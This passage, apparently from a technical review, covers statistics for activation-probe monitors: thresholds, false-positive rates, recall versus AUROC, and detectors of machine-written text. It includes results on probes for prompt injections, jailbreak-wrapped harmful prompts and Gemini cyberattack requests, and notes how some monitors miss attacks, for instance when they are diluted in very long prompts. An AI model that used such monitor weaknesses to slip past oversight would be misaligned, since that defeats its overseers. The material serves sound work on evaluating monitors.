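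### Texts from the same source

Both the Beta and the binomial results assume independent texts. Texts from the same author or website share features that may set off the probe, so a second text from the same source adds less information than a text from a new source.

Suppose the rate set has G groups of m texts each, the false-positive rate is p, and ρ is the correlation between two texts from the same group in whether the probe flags them. Each group contributes m variances and m(m − 1) covariances, so the variance of the measured rate is

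p(1 − p)/(Gm) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The factor in brackets, called the design effect, is the number of texts divided by the number of independent texts that would be equally informative. For 100 authors with 30 texts each and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 3.9, so the 3,000 texts are as informative as about 770 independent ones. If the probe flags either all or none of each author's texts, ρ is 1 and the 3,000 texts are only as informative as 100 independent ones.

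Duplicates are the extreme case. In Kale and Vishwanath's training data, the 445–584 formatted attacks had 111–139 distinct clean twins, because attacks on the same user task share one twin. A test that counted one twin per attack would overstate the number of clean texts about fourfold.

A bootstrap by group avoids estimating ρ. The developer draws G groups at random with replacement, keeps every text in each group drawn, and recalculates the rate. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* uses 5,000 repetitions and resamples whole medical specialties, requests or tasks, depending on the benchmark. Kale and Vishwanath resample the user's tasks and the attacker's tasks separately, because two runs can share a user task or an attacker task.

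The bootstrap fails when there are no false positives, because every resample then also has a rate of zero. The rule of three still works if you apply it to groups. With 100 authors and no false positives, at most about 3% of authors would set off the probe in a sample of this size. If every author contributes the same number of texts, the rate per text can't exceed that limit either. The bootstrap is also unreliable with only a few groups, since the sample may have missed the kind of source that causes most false positives.

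Grouping also matters for the threshold set, because a threshold chosen from a thousand emails by ten people can be far from one chosen from a thousand emails by a thousand people. Near copies must also stay together, in either the threshold set or the rate set.

### Tokens, documents and conversations

A false-positive rate needs a unit. A rate of 0.01% per token sounds very low, but it adds up when a monitor takes the highest token score. If tokens were independent, the share of clean 2,000-token documents flagged would be

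1 − (1 − 0.0001)^2,000 ≈ 18%

If false alarms aren't independent, the rate per token doesn't determine the rate per document. The document rate could be as low as 0.01% if false alarms occurred together in the same few documents, and would be 20% if no document had more than one, and more token-level data can't narrow this range.

The solution is to measure the false-positive rate over whatever unit an alarm interrupts. If that unit is a document, the developer takes the highest token score in each clean document and applies the methods above to those scores. For a document of 2,000 tokens with independent scores, keeping the false-positive rate per document at 1% would require a threshold that flags only about 0.0005% of clean tokens.

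De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, set thresholds this way for probes that try to predict when a model is about to start repeating itself endlessly. The probe scores every token of a reply as the model writes it. They chose the lowest threshold that flagged one or more tokens in at most a set share of healthy replies, such as 5%. They drew ten replies to each prompt and kept all ten together in either the validation set or the test set.

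For an AI agent, the right unit for counting false positives may be larger than one reply. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* runs each AgentDojo case ten times and counts a false alarm if the probe flags any of the safe attempts. With a 5% false-positive rate per attempt and ten independent safe attempts, about 40% of cases would count as false alarms. This per-case rate suits a system that retries tasks, but not one that runs each task once.

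Two monitors with the same false-positive rate can also raise different numbers of false alarms on the same conversations. If the rate is 1% and 100 clean conversations contain 20 replies each, a monitor that checks every reply raises about 20 false alarms, while one that checks each conversation once raises about one.

### Equal AUROC, different recall

After setting the threshold, the developer can measure recall at a known false-positive rate. Probes with the same AUROC can differ greatly in this recall, because AUROC averages over all thresholds, including many that nobody would use.

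Suppose two probes, A and B, both give clean texts scores with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Texts with the target pattern have a mean score of 1.58 and a standard deviation of 0.5 with probe A, and a mean of 3.16 and a standard deviation of 2 with probe B. If the scores for each group of texts are normally distributed, AUROC = Φ(μ/√(1 + σ²)), where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores for texts with the target pattern, so both probes have an AUROC of 0.92.

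| Probe | AUROC | Recall at 1% false positives | Recall at 5% | Recall at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (positives close together) | 0.92 | 7% | 45% | 93% |
| B (positives spread out) | 0.92 | 66% | 78% | 88% |

A threshold of 2.33 gives both probes a 1% false-positive rate. Nearly all of probe A's positives score above the average clean text but below 2.33. Probe B gives some positives very low scores, so it misses them even at lenient thresholds, but most of its positives score higher than almost all clean texts. Probe A therefore has higher recall than probe B at a 20% false-positive rate but far lower recall at 1%.

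Uncertainty in the threshold also makes recall uncertain. If the threshold is the tenth-highest of 1,000 clean scores, the true false-positive rate may be anywhere from 0.48% to 1.70%. Over that range, probe A's recall ranges from 2% to 14% and probe B's from 61% to 70%. This is in addition to the binomial uncertainty from the number of positives.

Real monitors can rank inputs well and still miss many positives. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, a monitor for high-stakes inputs that combined activations with word features had an AUROC of 0.957 but caught only 64% of those inputs at the threshold for a 5% false-positive budget. Part of this loss came from a conservative threshold, which had to be the highest clean score because only 69 clean cases were available to set it. The false-positive rate on the test set was 0.7%, well under the budget. A monitor that predicted refusals had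 an AUROC of 0.935 and caught 72% of them at an actual false-positive rate of 2.4%.

The AgentDojo results were more extreme. A probe on mean activations had an AUROC of 0.92 for single attempts, but at the 5% threshold it caught none of the 38 cases with an unsafe attempt. These figures are not directly comparable, because the AUROC is per attempt and the threshold had to allow for ten attempts per case. Recall is also uncertain with only 38 positives. For another AgentDojo probe, which caught 2 of them, the exact interval for recall is 0.6–17.8%.

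Training a probe specifically for low false-positive rates can raise recall there while lowering AUROC. In an exploratory test, the same paper fitted the refusal monitor to rank texts well only at false-positive rates up to 10%. AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but recall at the 10% limit rose from 78% to 81%, with fewer false alarms. The test data had already been inspected, and a version aimed at 5% reduced recall from 72% to 57%, so these results don't establish that such training improves probes in general.

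De Negri and colleagues compared probes for repetition loops by the share of the last 256 tokens before a loop that each probe flagged, with false alarms in 5% of healthy replies. In the Apertus model, AUROC was above 0.96 at every layer, but the flagged share was seven times higher at the best layer than at the worst. Validation AUROC ranked 27 probes consistently, but that ranking agreed only weakly with their ranking by flagged share on test data (rank correlation 0.33). Ranking the probes by flagged share on validation data predicted the test ranking much better (correlation 0.94).

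### Comparing a probe with the model's own refusals

A model that refuses harmful requests is a detector with one fixed threshold, and its false positives are the harmless prompts it refuses. A probe that flags more prompts will usually catch more harmful ones too, so a fair comparison sets the probe's threshold to give the same false-positive rate as the model's refusals.

*Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) made this comparison for 15 chat models with up to 32 billion parameters and 38 methods of reading their activations. The methods included linear probes, small neural networks and Latent Guard, an earlier detector that compares activations with the average harmful and harmless activation at every layer. The methods used activations from either the last token of the user's request or the last token before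 the reply.

The test set had 1,712 harmful prompts, disguised by misspellings, slang, persuasive arguments or jailbreak wrappers, and 536 harmless ones with similar wrappers or alarming words. A reply counted as a refusal if it contained a phrase from a fixed list. The median model refused 4.5% of the harmless prompts and 32% of the harmful ones. For each model, Mishra and colleagues set every reader's threshold so that the reader flagged as many harmless prompts as the model had refused. The table gives the median percentage of harmful prompts flagged.

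| Detector | What it reads | Harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own refusals | – | 32 |
| Latent Guard | End of the request | 23 |
| Linear probe, 2,000 examples per class | End of the request | 32 |
| Text classifier on sentence embeddings, same examples | Text only | 33 |
| Latent Guard | Just before the reply | 44 |
| Linear probe, 2,000 examples per class | Just before the reply | 30 |
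| Llama Guard 3, a separate safety model | Text only | 40 |

Latent Guard's median gain is 7.4 points when the two methods are compared within each model, with a clear gain in 12 of the 15 models and a clear loss in none. This is smaller than the 12-point difference between 44% and 32% because those figures are medians taken separately over the models.

Mishra and colleagues argue that even this gain comes mostly from better detection of the model's decision to refuse. Refusal detectors built at the same position caught 40–45%, about as many as Latent Guard. More labelled examples of harm should have helped a linear probe at that position if it were detecting harmfulness, but they made it worse. Its median change relative to refusals fell from +8.2 points with 100 examples per class to −2.5 with 2,000.

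They also looked at prompts that one model refused and another answered, and measured whether each model's score followed its own behaviour. The measure is 0 when the score is the same in both models. It was 0.49 for the probability that a model opens its reply with a refusal, 0.42 for Latent Guard just before the reply, and 0.05 for Latent Guard at the end of the request. Of the 38 readers, all those with a value of at least 0.25 beat the refusals, by a median of 4 to 10 points. None of the others gained more than 3 points.

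The gain can come only from harmful prompts that count as answered, meaning that the reply contains no listed refusal phrase. Latent Guard flagged a median 18% of these and missed 6% of the prompts the model refused. However, in a sample of 135 replies counted as answers, only 13 gave harmful help. Most of the others were partial or sanitised replies, or refusals worded differently. Flagging such prompts therefore makes up for errors in the phrase list more than for errors by the model.

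This last argument is weaker than the others because the sample was drawn from all such replies, not just those that Latent Guard flagged. The researchers read the openings of 12 flagged replies and found that three or four complied outright. Some of the gain may therefore be harm that the model failed to refuse, and someone would have to judge the full replies to measure how much.

The thresholds depend on few texts. A rate of 4.5% on 536 prompts means about 24 flagged prompts, with an exact interval of roughly 2.9–6.6%, and Qwen2.5-14B refused only about seven prompts. To account for this, Mishra and colleagues resampled the prompts 1,000 times and reset the threshold each time. Latent Guard still showed a gain in most models, but differences of a few points between readers are less certain.

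There was one exception to the general pattern. With thresholds set only on the 236 harmless prompts with alarming words, linear probes trained on 2,000 examples per class caught about 50 percentage points more harmful prompts than the refusals did. The probes' training data included many harmless prompts of this kind. But the false alarms had moved to another kind of clean text. At the same threshold, the probe at the end of the request flagged 59% of the harmless prompts in jailbreak wrappers, compared with 4% for the refusals.

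Setting thresholds on ordinary harmless prompts made detection look much better. The researchers chose each threshold so that the detector flagged these prompts as often as the model refused them, a median of 1%. The linear probe at the end of the request then flagged 79% of the harmful jailbreak prompts that the model had answered. But it also flagged 35% of the reworded harmless prompts, and Latent Guard flagged 30–40% of them, depending on its training set.

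## Detecting style, with machine-written text as the main case

A single sentence can make a request harmful, but the evidence that text is machine-written is usually spread across many word choices and phrases, each adding a little. The detector's error rate therefore depends on the length of the text. Suppose each token scores 0.2 standard deviations higher on average in machine-written text than in human text, and the token scores are independent. The mean over n tokens then separates the two classes by d′ = 0.2√n. With normally distributed scores and a threshold halfway between the classes, the results are as follows.

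| Tokens | d′ | AUROC | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1 | 0.76 | 31% |
| 100 | 2 | 0.92 | 16% |
| 400 | 4 | 0.998 | 2.3% |

Neighbouring tokens aren't independent, so real detectors improve more slowly with text length than they would if tokens were independent. Still, a detector that averages weak evidence across tokens should wrongly flag short texts most often, while one that takes the highest token score wrongly flags long texts most often.

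Style also comes in degrees and depends on topic and genre as well as on the author. A legal notice, for example, is formal no matter who wrote it. When Quaremba and colleagues plotted a Llama model's activations, each genre had its own region, and human and machine texts formed separate clusters within each region. A single threshold has to work across all these genres.

### A direction for machine-written text

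Quaremba and colleagues read the activation at the last token of each text, at every layer of Llama-3-8B. They reduced each layer's 4,096 coordinates to the top 100 principal components and fitted a logistic regression to them. They then scaled each layer's weight vector to length 1 and averaged the layers' scores to get the final score. A second version fitted one probe to the combined components from all layers. Reducing the coordinates mainly saves memory, since using all of them raised AUC slightly on the hardest benchmark.

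They compared these probes with 16 other detectors in 16 settings, four from each of four benchmarks. Each setting had 1,500 training texts and 500 test texts, half of them human-written. To test outside the training domain, they trained a probe on one setting and tested it on another from the same benchmark. In these tests, they compared the probes with only the four strongest trained rivals. The table gives results for the version that averages over layers, with gains over the best rival in hundredths of AUC.

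| Benchmark | What differs between settings | AUC, same setting | AUC, other settings | Gain, other settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DetectRL | Genre | 1.00 | 0.94–0.99 | 0.4–7.5 |
| MultiSocial | Language | 0.92–0.96 | 0.87–0.93 | 4.0–5.1 |
| RAID | Model that wrote the text | 0.97–0.99 | 0.93–0.99 | 1.5–3.2 |
| TSM | Wikipedia editing task | 0.90–0.98 | 0.81–0.95 | 7.2–11.9 |

The often-quoted gain of 11 points is therefore close to the maximum, while the average over the 16 settings is 5.7 points. The probes did worst when a machine had only continued a human paragraph (0.81) or made small changes to the style of a short text (0.86).

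The probes' weight vectors were very similar within a benchmark but only moderately similar between benchmarks, so the probes may do worse on text from an unrelated source than they did in the transfer tests.

The probes came close to their best AUC with 10 to 100 training texts. Computing the principal components used all 1,500 texts, but the pattern was the same without that step. This result covers only test texts from the training setting, so it doesn't show that 100 texts are enough for a probe that must work on new genres.

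On the arXiv texts, AUC rose with text length about as expected, from 0.85 with 25 characters to 0.97 with 125 and 0.99 with 200. More surprisingly, reading only the last token beat averaging over all tokens by 0.02 to 0.16 on the Wikipedia tasks, even though style runs through a whole text. Attention has apparently gathered much of the evidence by the end of the text.

### Scores for partly machine-written text

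Quaremba and colleagues found that scores rise with the amount of AI editing. They tested 800 human texts that an AI system had polished, 200 at each of four levels from extremely minor to major, and measured how much the meaning, characters and words had changed. The layer-averaged score correlated strongly with all three measures, although its training labels were only "human" or "machine". The joint probe's correlations were moderate.

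A correlation doesn't show whether a threshold can separate lightly edited text from unedited text. In a preliminary test on another collection, the researchers used two thresholds on the score to sort 200 texts into human, AI-edited and AI-generated. Accuracy was 85%. The F1 score was 0.985 for AI-generated text, 0.81 for human text and 0.75 for edited text. Nearly all of the roughly 30 errors must therefore have come from confusing human text with edited text. A writer who used no AI is much more likely to be falsely accused if the rule forbids AI editing than if it forbids only fully generated text.

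### What a balanced AUC leaves open

Quaremba and colleagues do not report a false-positive rate on human text. Each test set has only about 250 human texts, so even a probe that flagged none of them could have a true false-positive rate of up to about 1.2%.

The AUC outside the training domain also doesn't show how scores shift between domains, because the researchers calculated it separately for each target setting. A threshold set on arXiv texts might therefore flag human posts on Reddit much more often than human texts on arXiv, even if the AUC is the same for both.

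The probes' scores, read as probabilities, had calibration errors of at most 0.01. But this was measured only on the DetectRL settings that the probes had trained on, where their AUC was already 1.00, so it is weak evidence of how well calibrated the scores would be on harder text.

### Recall at a fixed false-positive rate

*SV-Detect* (Vishnyakov and Gaintseva, 2026) describes a related detector and reports some of the missing figures. The method fits a direction that separates human from machine text at each layer of GPT-Neo-2.7B, a small open model. It then averages a text's activations over all tokens at each layer and measures the cosine similarity between that average and the layer's direction. A second logistic regression combines these similarities into one score.

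The detector for MIRAGE, a benchmark of generated, polished and rewritten text, uses a separate direction fitted for each of the three kinds. All the machine-written training texts came from GPT-3.5-Turbo. The same detector was then applied to DetectRL without retraining, which is a harder test than moving between settings of one benchmark.

| Test texts | AUROC | Recall at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|
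| MIRAGE, generated | 0.991 | 96% |
| MIRAGE, polished | 0.951 | 80% |
| MIRAGE, rewritten | 0.950 | 80% |
| DetectRL, written by GPT-3.5 | 0.994 | 97% |
| DetectRL, written by Llama-2 | 0.973 | 88% |
| DetectRL, written by PaLM-2 | 0.874 | 57% |
| DetectRL, written by Claude | 0.866 | 44% |

The detector worked best on text from the model that had produced its training text. In the last two rows, AUROC differs by less than 0.01, but recall differs by 13 percentage points.

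The 5% rate holds only for the human texts in each test set, so the table doesn't show what rate to expect on other human texts. A rate of 5% is also high for a detector that may be used to accuse writers.

The method for finding the direction had a large effect on how well detection transferred between genres. Vishnyakov and Gaintseva trained on each of four DetectRL genres and tested on the other three. Logistic regression had an average AUROC of 0.92 over the 12 transfers, and its worst was 0.82. The difference of means averaged 0.86, with a worst of 0.72. The first principal component of the differences between machine and human texts averaged 0.78, with a worst of 0.51. The principal component may have done so badly because the texts differed mainly in topic.

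RepreGuard, a detector that Chen, Wu and colleagues published in 2025, finds its direction much as that weakest method does. It takes the first principal component of the differences between human and machine activations, averaged over tokens. Quaremba and colleagues ran it on Llama-3-8B as a baseline. In familiar settings, its AUC was 0.90–0.98 on DetectRL but 0.50–0.60 on the Wikipedia tasks. In unfamiliar settings, its AUC was 0.52–0.77 on DetectRL and close to chance across languages.

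This comparison may be unfair to RepreGuard. All 16 of its results in familiar settings are multiples of 0.002, as accuracies on 500 texts would be. AUCs calculated from 250 × 250 pairs would rarely all be such round numbers. The researchers may have calculated AUC from RepreGuard's yes-or-no classifications instead of its underlying scores, which would understate how well it ranks texts.

Both studies found that the choice of language model affects results. Replacing Llama-3-8B with a Qwen model of the same size raised AUC by 0.01 to 0.03 on the Wikipedia tasks. In Vishnyakov and Gaintseva's study, replacing GPT-Neo with a smaller Qwen model raised AUROC from 0.83 to 0.96 when the detector was trained on news and tested on creative writing.

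Reading activations also takes more extra computation for detecting style than for monitoring an agent, because someone has to run a language model just to check the text. Vishnyakov and Gaintseva measured 25.7 milliseconds per text for their detector and 7.2 for RoBERTa-Base, a small text classifier. When texts were processed in batches, RoBERTa-Base was about 17 times as fast.

### What these detectors respond to

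Vishnyakov and Gaintseva translated a direction into words for four language models by passing it through the step that each model uses to choose its next token. The words on the machine side included "utilizing", "utilization" and "endeavors" in all four models, and "leveraging" and "captivating" in some. The human side had casual words such as "anyway", "basically" and "really".

The paper's lists also differ in spelling, which the paper doesn't discuss. The human side includes British spellings such as "organise", "analysed" and "licences", while the machine side includes American ones such as "color", "behaviors" and "favorable". This may be because part of the human training text came from XSum, a collection of BBC articles. If spelling does affect the score, an American writer would be slightly more likely to be flagged than a British one for the same prose.

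To find out how much such visible features explain, they also built a classifier from search patterns for dashes, stock connectives, "polished" vocabulary, formatting and similar markers. Its AUROC was 0.76–0.82 on MIRAGE and 0.88–0.91 on DetectRL. The full detector scored higher by 0.13–0.24 on MIRAGE and 0.09–0.12 on DetectRL. The activations therefore carry information that this list of patterns misses, though a longer list or a classifier trained on whole texts might recover some of it.

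A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that gives a more detailed view of an activation by rewriting it as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Kuznetsov, Kushnareva and colleagues (2025), in *Feature-Level Insights into Artificial Text Detection with Sparse Autoencoders*, used a dictionary of about 16,000 features for Gemma-2-2B. They summed each feature's values over the tokens of a text and trained a decision-tree classifier on the totals. It outperformed the same type of classifier trained on average activations, and only 1–2% of the features contributed much to it.

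Some features worked as detectors on their own. Applying a threshold to one feature usually amounted to checking whether it was active anywhere in the text. Kuznetsov and colleagues read texts that strongly activated the most useful features and linked those features to needless complexity, assertive claims, wordy introductions, repetition and formality. The repetition feature separated text by GPT-3.5 and later GPT models from human text almost perfectly.

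These features did not work across all models and genres. Two of the most general ones did worse than chance on text from older models such as Flan and T0. Others worked in only one genre, such as excessive detail in financial answers or an unsuitable tone in medical ones. Student essays and restaurant reviews were the hardest to classify, and the researchers concluded that prompting a model for a more personal, informal style makes its text harder to detect.

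The features' names are also uncertain. An automatic labelling service had described the "assertive claims" feature as responding to keywords about diabetes and the "complexity" feature as responding to mathematical expressions.

Another complication was that human and machine texts were formatted differently. In the main dataset, human texts often had a space before a comma or a comma after a line break, probably because of how the collectors had processed them. GPT-4o put double line breaks in almost every text. Kuznetsov and colleagues found little overlap between the features most sensitive to these quirks and the features their classifier relied on. But the best feature for detecting the Bloom models also responded to text length and long ellipses, and the best one for recent GPT models responded to length.

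### Which human writers are at risk

Most evidence on real false positives comes from finished detectors. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025), a University of Chicago working paper, tested three commercial detectors and an open-source RoBERTa classifier trained on GPT-2 output. The paper used 1,992 human passages from before 2020, so no recent language model could have written them. The table shows the percentage of human passages each detector flagged.

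| Genre | Passages | Average words | Pangram | GPTZero | OriginalityAI | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | 200 | 80 | 0.5 | 2.4 | 1.7 | 31 |
| Restaurant reviews | 100 | 133 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 2.2 | 52 |
| Blogs | 200 | 199 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 65 |
| News | 300 | 460 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 78 |
| Résumés | 192 | 790 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 69 |
| Novels | 1,000 | 967 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 53 |

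The commercial detectors flagged short reviews most often, which makes sense if longer passages give them more evidence. For passages under 50 words, the highest false-positive rates were 2.5% for Pangram and 3.3% for GPTZero, both on restaurant reviews. Those rates come from only about 30 passages, so each reflects roughly one false alarm.

These figures are somewhat optimistic, because Jabarian and Imas chose a threshold for each genre using the same passages. With a threshold of 0.5 for every genre, Pangram flagged none of the 1,992 passages, OriginalityAI 0.1%, GPTZero 0.7% and RoBERTa 95%. Half the passages were from novels, so these overall rates would not apply to a website that checks reviews.

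None of these results is broken down by the writer's first language. The best-known evidence on its effect is *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, by Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023). On average, the seven detectors tested wrongly flagged more than half of the English exam essays by non-native speakers, but few essays by American schoolchildren. Limited vocabulary makes a text more predictable, and most of those detectors treated predictability as a sign of machine writing.

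That finding may not carry over to linear probes. A probe that associates machine writing with polished, formal vocabulary could give low scores to simple prose and high scores to text by a second-language writer who has learned a formal style. The studies of probes described here don't test this. The German, Russian and Chinese posts in MultiSocial test detection in other languages, not on English written by learners.

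A suitable test would use essays written before 2020 on the same questions, by writers whose first language is known. The developer would apply one threshold to all the essays and report the false-positive rate for each first language and level of proficiency. Essays that writers drafted alone and then polished with AI would need a separate group, because second-language writers may have more reason to use such help.

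### A cap on false positives

Jabarian and Imas propose that an institution first set a policy cap, the highest false-positive rate it will accept. The institution then adjusts each detector's threshold until the false-positive rate on relevant human text is below the cap, and compares how much machine-written text the detectors miss. They use a shared cap because the same threshold, such as 0.9, can give different false-positive rates for different detectors. By this measure, Pangram was the only detector to meet a 0.5% cap without losing much recall.

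The cap also affects how much AI assistance a rule allows in practice. Jabarian and Imas suggest a strict cap in education, partly because the higher threshold would let through work that a student had only corrected with a grammar tool. If scores rise with the amount of editing, the higher threshold should do this, but it will also let through some heavily edited texts.

The paper's strictest cap on the false-positive rate is 0.01%, or one in 10,000 human texts, which is too low to verify with 1,992 human passages. The smallest measurable rate above zero is 0.05%, so a detector can meet the cap only by flagging none of the passages, and even then its true rate could be as high as about 0.15%. Showing that the rate is below 0.01% would take about 30,000 human texts that were not used to set the threshold, with no false positives among them.

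### A worked design for "not X but Y"

A developer may want to detect one stylistic habit instead of machine writing in general. The following design, for a probe that detects the construction "not X but Y", is an illustration and is not based on an experiment.

The first task is to define the pattern. Here, a sentence counts if it denies a description that nobody in the context has suggested and replaces it with another. A sentence that corrects a real mistake doesn't count, even if it has the same form. For example, "The fire was not an accident but arson" is clean if the paragraph has already reported that the police suspected an accident.

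| Part | Example | Label | Does a search for "not … but" match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | A garden is not a hobby but a long conversation. | Pattern | Yes |
| Clean twin | A garden is, above all, a long conversation. | Clean | No |
| Look-alike, real correction | The poster is wrong. The train leaves not at nine but at ten. | Clean | Yes |
| Look-alike, ordinary negation | She did not ring, but she left a note. | Clean | Yes |
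| Held-out phrasing | The strike was less a protest than a farewell. | Pattern | No |
| Look-alike for the held-out phrasing | The repair cost less in May than in June. | Clean | No |

The developer could then proceed as follows.

1. Collect 300 passages of about 150 words in several genres, half by people and half by language models. In half of each group, the construction is already present.
2. Have an editor remove the construction where it occurs and insert it where it doesn't. This gives 300 positives and 300 twins with the same topics, genres and authors. Half of each class has been edited, so traces of editing don't reveal the label. The editor also keeps the lengths similar.
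3. Add 300 look-alikes, including real corrections, ordinary negation and phrases such as "not only cheap but fast", which doesn't deny the first description.
4. Vary the wording of the positives between "not X but Y", "it isn't X, it's Y" and "Y, not X". Keep "less X than Y" out of training and tuning, along with its twins and look-alikes.
5. Fit a logistic regression to the activation at the punctuation mark that ends the sentence. By then, the model has read both descriptions and the preceding context. Choose the layer by holding out one of the three training phrasings at a time, and keep each passage in the same part as its twin.
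6. Collect 6,000 ordinary documents by different authors. Use half to set the threshold and half to measure the false-positive rate, taking the highest sentence score in each document.

Auditing the flagged documents matters more here than in a test for machine-written text. A date before 2020 is good evidence that a person wrote a text, but not that the text lacks this construction, which people used long before language models did.

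If the probe fails, comparing its results across the groups helps explain why. If it often wrongly flags the look-alikes, that suggests it has learned negation or contrast. If it also flags the twins, it is probably responding to the kind of passage in which the construction tends to appear. If it does well on the training phrasings but not on "less X than Y", that suggests it depends on the word "not".

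An editor may object to a stylistic feature only when a text uses it often. In that case, the number of flagged sentences per 1,000 words is a more useful score, and the threshold should apply to that number.

The obvious alternative to a probe is a search pattern that finds "not" followed by "but" in the same sentence. It takes almost no compute, and anyone can see why it flagged a text. If the target is only that sequence of words, the search is correct by definition, so a probe can't be more accurate.

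The probe might be useful when the label depends on context, as in the arson example, because a search within one sentence gives the same answer in both contexts. It might also recognise phrasings that nobody thought to list. Adding a search for "less … than" would catch the sentence about the strike, but also the one about the repair.

To find out whether the probe is worth running, the developer should write search patterns for all the training phrasings and fix them before looking at the held-out examples. The developer should then run the search and the probe on the same test texts, with the probe's threshold set to match the search's false-positive rate on ordinary documents. The probe is worth running if it catches more of the held-out phrasing, or if it flags fewer real corrections without missing more of the pattern.

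The two methods can also be combined. If the search selects candidate sentences and the probe rejects some of them, the combination can't raise more false alarms than the search alone, and the model has to process only the documents that contain candidates. But this combination misses every phrasing that the search misses. Flagging a sentence when either method flags it would catch more phrasings, though the false-positive rate could be as high as the sum of the two methods' rates.

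## What a false-positive rate means in use

The person who handles a monitor's alarms sees only the flagged texts, so the most important figure for them is precision, the share of flagged texts that have the target pattern. Precision can be very low even when the false-positive rate is low, because patterns such as attacks are usually rare, and false alarms from the many clean texts can outnumber the correct ones.

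### Base rates and precision

Suppose a monitor with 90% recall scans a million texts, 1,000 of which have the pattern. It correctly flags 900 of them. The number of false flags depends on its false-positive rate on the other 999,000 texts.

| False-positive rate | True flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 900 | 49,950 | 1.8% |
| 1% | 900 | 9,990 | 8.3% |
| 0.1% | 900 | 999 | 47% |
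| 0.01% | 900 | 100 | 90% |

If π is the base rate (the share of all texts that have the pattern), r the recall and f the false-positive rate, then

precision = πr / [πr + (1 − π)f]

For a rare pattern, recall hardly affects precision. At a 1% false-positive rate, perfect recall would raise the precision in the table only from 8.3% to 9.1%. Precision on a balanced test set is a poor guide to precision when the pattern is rare. With equal numbers of positive and clean texts, 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate give a precision of 99%.

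In Kale and Vishwanath's simulated traffic, 1% of tool outputs contained an injection. The standard probe flagged nearly a third of all outputs at the default threshold, so at most about 3% of its flags could be correct. For the probe trained on matched negatives, the maximum was about 14%.

Whether low precision is acceptable depends on what an alarm triggers. If a person spends two minutes on each flagged text, the 1% rate in the table requires 363 hours of reading and the 0.1% rate requires 63. If the alarm blocks a reply, the 1% rate results in 9,990 refusals of legitimate requests. If it only starts a second automatic check, a false alarm just uses some computing time.

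### Four false-positive rates for one Gemini probe

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind built probes that detect requests to Gemini for help with cyberattacks. They measured false positives separately on four kinds of clean text:

- Ordinary short prompts, mostly from real traffic. The final test used only coding prompts, while the prompts for choosing the threshold had nothing to do with coding.
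- Short look-alikes, such as a request to explain how a past data breach happened.
- Conversations of several turns about security that never become malicious.
- Coding prompts padded with whole code repositories, averaging more than 900,000 tokens.

They chose each threshold to minimise a weighted average of error rates on validation data. False alarms on ordinary prompts had a weight of 50, missed attacks 5, and false alarms on look-alikes 2. Because the weights apply to rates and clean prompts are far more common than attacks, a single missed attack can still count for more than a single false alarm. If one prompt in 1,000 is an attack, the 10:1 ratio between ordinary false alarms and misses makes one missed attack count about 100 times as much as one ordinary false alarm.

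The table gives error rates in per cent. All the probes except the fourth learned only from short prompts.

| Detector | Ordinary | Short look-alikes | Multi-turn look-alikes | Long clean prompts | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean over tokens | 1.05 | 11.4 | 8.2 | 0.5 | 13.7 | 99.1 |
| Linear, highest moving average | 1.01 | 16.8 | 75.4 | 13.6 | 11.4 | 1.7 |
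| Attention | 0.3 | 10.1 | 3.3 | 0.0 | 10.0 | 87.9 |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 0.6 | 7.0 | 4.9 | 1.2 | 9.4 | 1.3 |
| Attention within short windows | 0.7 | 6.7 | 11.5 | 1.2 | 8.6 | 3.0 |
| Probe found by AlphaEvolve | 0.1 | 5.4 | 6.6 | 1.7 | 9.7 | 4.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 0.3 | 14.1 | 19.7 | 0.7 | 8.6 | 6.1 |

Long prompts caused false alarms in some probes and missed attacks in others. The ordinary attention probe raised no false alarms on them but missed 88% of the attacks, probably because its attention shares must add up to 1. Suppose two tokens of an attack each get 1,000 times the weight of any other token. Together they receive 67% of the attention in a prompt of 1,000 tokens but only 0.2% in one of 900,000, so they barely affect the probe's score in the longer prompt.

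Taking the maximum over tokens avoids the dilution, but a long clean prompt then has many more chances to exceed the threshold. The linear probe with a moving average flagged 13.6% of long clean prompts. Kramár and colleagues also trained an attention probe normally and switched it to taking maxima for the test. It missed no long attacks but flagged 44% of long clean prompts.

Two designs reduced both errors without training on long prompts. One calculates an attention-weighted average within each short window and keeps the highest result, so each token is weighted only against its neighbours. The other came from AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the versions that score best. This design scales values with learned gates, then takes the highest and lowest across tokens. Training an attention probe on long prompts worked about as well but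 was 22 times as expensive.

No detector was best on every kind of text, so the one ranked highest overall may not be the best choice for a particular use. Some columns are also based on few examples. The multi-turn percentages are all multiples of 1/61, which suggests a set of 61 conversations. If so, the difference between 11.5% and 6.6% is the difference between seven false positives and four.

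The window probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary prompts, which is low for a research result. But if one in 1,000 prompts were an attack, only about 12% of the prompts flagged by a probe with that rate and 91% recall would be attacks. Giving missed attacks less weight in training could raise this share but would lower recall. With a weight of 1 instead of 5, the same design flagged 0.2% of ordinary prompts and missed 17% of short attacks, up from 8.6%.

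### Sending uncertain cases to a language model

A cascade uses the probe to decide which texts to send to a detector that needs more compute. In the version Kramár and colleagues studied, the probe has two thresholds. It clears texts that score below the lower one, flags those above the upper one, and sends the rest to a prompted language model.

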